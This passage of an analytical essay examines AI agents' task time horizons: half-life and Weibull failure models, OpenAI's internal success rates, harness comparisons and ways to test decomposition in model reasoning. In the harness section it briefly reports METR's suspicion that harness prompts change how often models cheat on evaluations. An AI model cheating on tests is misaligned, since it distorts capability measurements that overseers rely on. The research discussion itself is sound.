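The 50% horizon h then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32h, and its 99% horizon would be h/69.

The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's original data fairly well, but it predicts longer 80% horizons than METR has since measured. For GPT-5 on the earlier task suite, the forum user tdko recorded METR's figures as a 50% horizon of 2 h 17 min and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With that 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

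Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton replaced the formula with a Weibull distribution, 2^(−(t/h)^K), which statisticians use to study how long things last. The failure rate is constant when K is 1, but falls as the task goes on when K is below 1. In that case, agents do better than the original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

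This makes a large difference at high reliability. The table compares the constant rate with two curves, the logistic and Hamilton's, that each pass through both of METR's estimates. It uses exactly 16 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. K is about 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.69 for Mythos Preview.

| Assumed curve | GPT-5 at 80% | GPT-5 at 99% | Mythos Preview at 80% | Mythos Preview at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
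| Constant failure rate | 44 min | 2 min | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| Logistic | 25 min | 29 s | 3 h 6 min | 4 min |
| Falling failure rate | 25 min | 14 s | 3 h 6 min | 2 min |

The 99% columns extrapolate far beyond METR's measurements, and a model might well do better on very short tasks than these curves predict. But on all three curves, the 99% horizon is only minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If so, a 99% horizon of four minutes would have to double nearly seven times to reach a working day.

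### Whether the failure rate really falls during a task

If the failure rate falls as an agent works, splitting a task between fresh agents would make success less likely, because each agent would start again in the riskiest phase. With K at 0.67, dividing a task at the 50% horizon into six equal parts would lower the success rate from 50% to 29%, even if no information were lost between the parts.

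However, the same data could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It would complete 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate based on the one-hour figure would predict only 34% for two-hour tasks and 12% for four-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall with length because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. But the rate is constant within each task, so splitting a task would neither help nor hurt.

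Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using METR's curves, which are based only on whether each run succeeded, not on when it went wrong. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that the mixture accounts for at least part of the effect. To settle the question, researchers would have to record where each failed run went wrong.

### Success on work inside AI companies

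METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which real work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model classified the sessions, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

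An intervention might correct the plan, supply a missing fact or fix one faulty step, so the number of interventions doesn't show which part of the process needed help. But people were clearly doing some of the decomposition. They set the research priorities and gave the agents goals that were already separated from a larger project. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI published an update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeeded without help.

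| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures offer another test of Ord's original model, which assumes a constant failure rate. If the tasks in the two groups take three and six hours on average, the model predicts that agents completing 46% of the shorter tasks would complete 21% of the longer ones, but they completed 35%. In March, the model would have predicted 5%, and they completed 13%. As in METR's data, success falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts.

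The figures also suggest slower growth than METR's. The 50% horizon roughly doubled in these seven months if the failure rate is constant, and became about 2.6 times as long if the rate falls with K at 0.67. It would have become 3.4 times as long if it had doubled every four months, the pace Newsroom America reports for METR's original plot.

A task's length explains only part of its difficulty for agents. Working alone, they completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring a run may take a person hours, but much of that time is spent repeating the same check.

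Naam uses the companies' data to estimate an 80% horizon on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Both are far below Mythos Preview's 3 h 06 min on METR's tasks. Some of the gap may come from METR's estimates of human times, since Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish a METR task up to ten times as fast. Still, others have also found that benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

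### Reasoning, training and step accuracy

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. It attributed the growth in task length up to that time mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agents have since become much better at stringing actions together.

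The growth in task length can be described as higher step accuracy, but that doesn't explain what caused it. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an increase in the horizon from one hour to 16 means the chance of failing in any given minute of human work fell from about 1.1% to 0.07%. Longer reasoning, better training or a better harness could each have produced that drop. The agent could also be making as many mistakes as before but repairing more of them, since only the mistakes that remain at the end affect METR's scores.

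Some direct evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps models complete longer tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, DeepSeek's reasoning model managed more than 25 times as many steps in one turn as the version that answered immediately, although adding numbers is much simpler than METR's tasks. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had ten times GPT-4's time horizon, but it came out 21 months later and differed in other ways.

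Training is hard to separate from reasoning because models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, often on problems that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's summary, this kind of training has driven progress in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. This matches the pattern in the November update, where models did best on tasks that software can score, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from practice on long tasks. To measure that, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that had the same amount of training, one on shorter tasks and the other on longer ones.

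### What changes when only the harness changes

If better harnesses had driven the growth, the same model should have a longer horizon in a newer, more elaborate harness than in a simple one. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and comparing the results with those from its default harnesses on the same task suite.

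METR's two defaults were ReAct and Triframe, which consults a sub-agent about strategy before every action. Neither company's product seemed to outperform these defaults. Earlier tests with a few other models had similar results.

This test is the most direct evidence on the harness's effect, but it covers only two models, and METR's estimates are noisy enough that it could miss a moderate advantage. METR had also developed its own harnesses for tasks like these. Few of the tasks take more than a day, so the test barely measures the benefit of features that carry work over many sessions, such as Anthropic's feature lists and progress files. It does show that models can reach horizons of several hours without a harness that writes out subgoals and assigns them to separate agents.

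The other experiments with a fixed model used different tasks, but their results can be compared as changes in the 50% horizon. If the failure rate is constant, a change that raises the success rate from a to b on the same tasks multiplies the 50% horizon by ln a / ln b. The table shows this factor for studies from earlier sections.

| Change to the harness | Success before and after | Implied growth in the 50% horizon |
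|---|---|---|
| Goal stack, GPT-4o on the harder AppWorld tasks | 30.2% → 31.7% | 1.04 times |
| Subgoals and a visual verifier, *LADDER* | 11.0% → 25.0% | 1.6 times |
| HiAgent's subgoals and summaries, GPT-4 Turbo | 21% → 42% | 1.8 times |
| Goal stack, Qwen3.5-9B on the harder AppWorld tasks | 8.6% → 30.7% | 2.1 times |
| Subgoals with search inside each one, Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld | 19% → 65% | 3.9 times |
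| Software that tries several plans, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld | 48.0% → 91.8% | 8.6 times |

These factors are rough. They depend on the tasks and would be larger if the failure rate fell. With K at 0.67, a factor of 1.8 becomes 2.4 and 8.6 becomes about 25. Subgoals with checks or summaries roughly doubled the horizon at best, equivalent to one of the four doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. The two larger gains came from systems that tried out alternatives in a simulated household, which is rarely possible in real work.

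A harness improvement also gives only a one-off gain, so harnesses would have to keep improving at a steady rate to explain a steady trend. METR found its trend using fairly simple harnesses, which suggests that most of the growth on its tasks probably came from the models. This inference doesn't hold for products such as multi-agent research systems, where the harness and the number of tokens changed along with the model.

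The model and the harness are also hard to separate. When Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen on successful runs that included a planning phase, it solved more issues even without a written plan. A harness can improve a later model by producing good training examples. In a test of the finished model, the planning phase would seem to add little, although it had helped to create the ability. METR suspects from its evaluations that the prompts in a harness also affect how often a model cheats, which can change the measured horizon without changing how well the model works.

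### Decomposition in private reasoning

ReAct doesn't require subgoals, but a model using it may still write them in its reasoning before each action. METR's comparison between harnesses therefore measures how much explicit decomposition by the software adds to what the model already does. If the gain is close to zero, the comparison can't show whether decomposition is useless for these tasks or the model already does it well enough alone.

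Reading a model's reasoning would help show what decomposition contributed, but companies often keep it private. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for its June evaluation, access that most outside researchers don't have. Corrêa and colleagues could read enough of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to find subgoals in its block-stacking solutions, but that doesn't show that the subgoals caused its success. A model might list sensible stages and then choose its actions for other reasons. Many coding agents similarly departed from the plans in their prompts. A record without subgoals also doesn't prove that the model had none, since it may represent an intermediate result internally without writing it down.

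Turning reasoning off doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition either, because the model also loses its calculations, its checks and its record of what it has tried. A more precise experiment would change one subgoal in the middle of the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether its actions followed the new subgoal. As a control, researchers would change an unrelated sentence of the same length. If only the subgoal change affected the model's actions, the written subgoals would be guiding its work. Researchers could then remove the subgoals from many runs, leave the rest of the reasoning intact, and measure how much the time horizon shrank. This would give only a minimum estimate of decomposition's contribution, because the model could form the same subgoals again a few sentences later.
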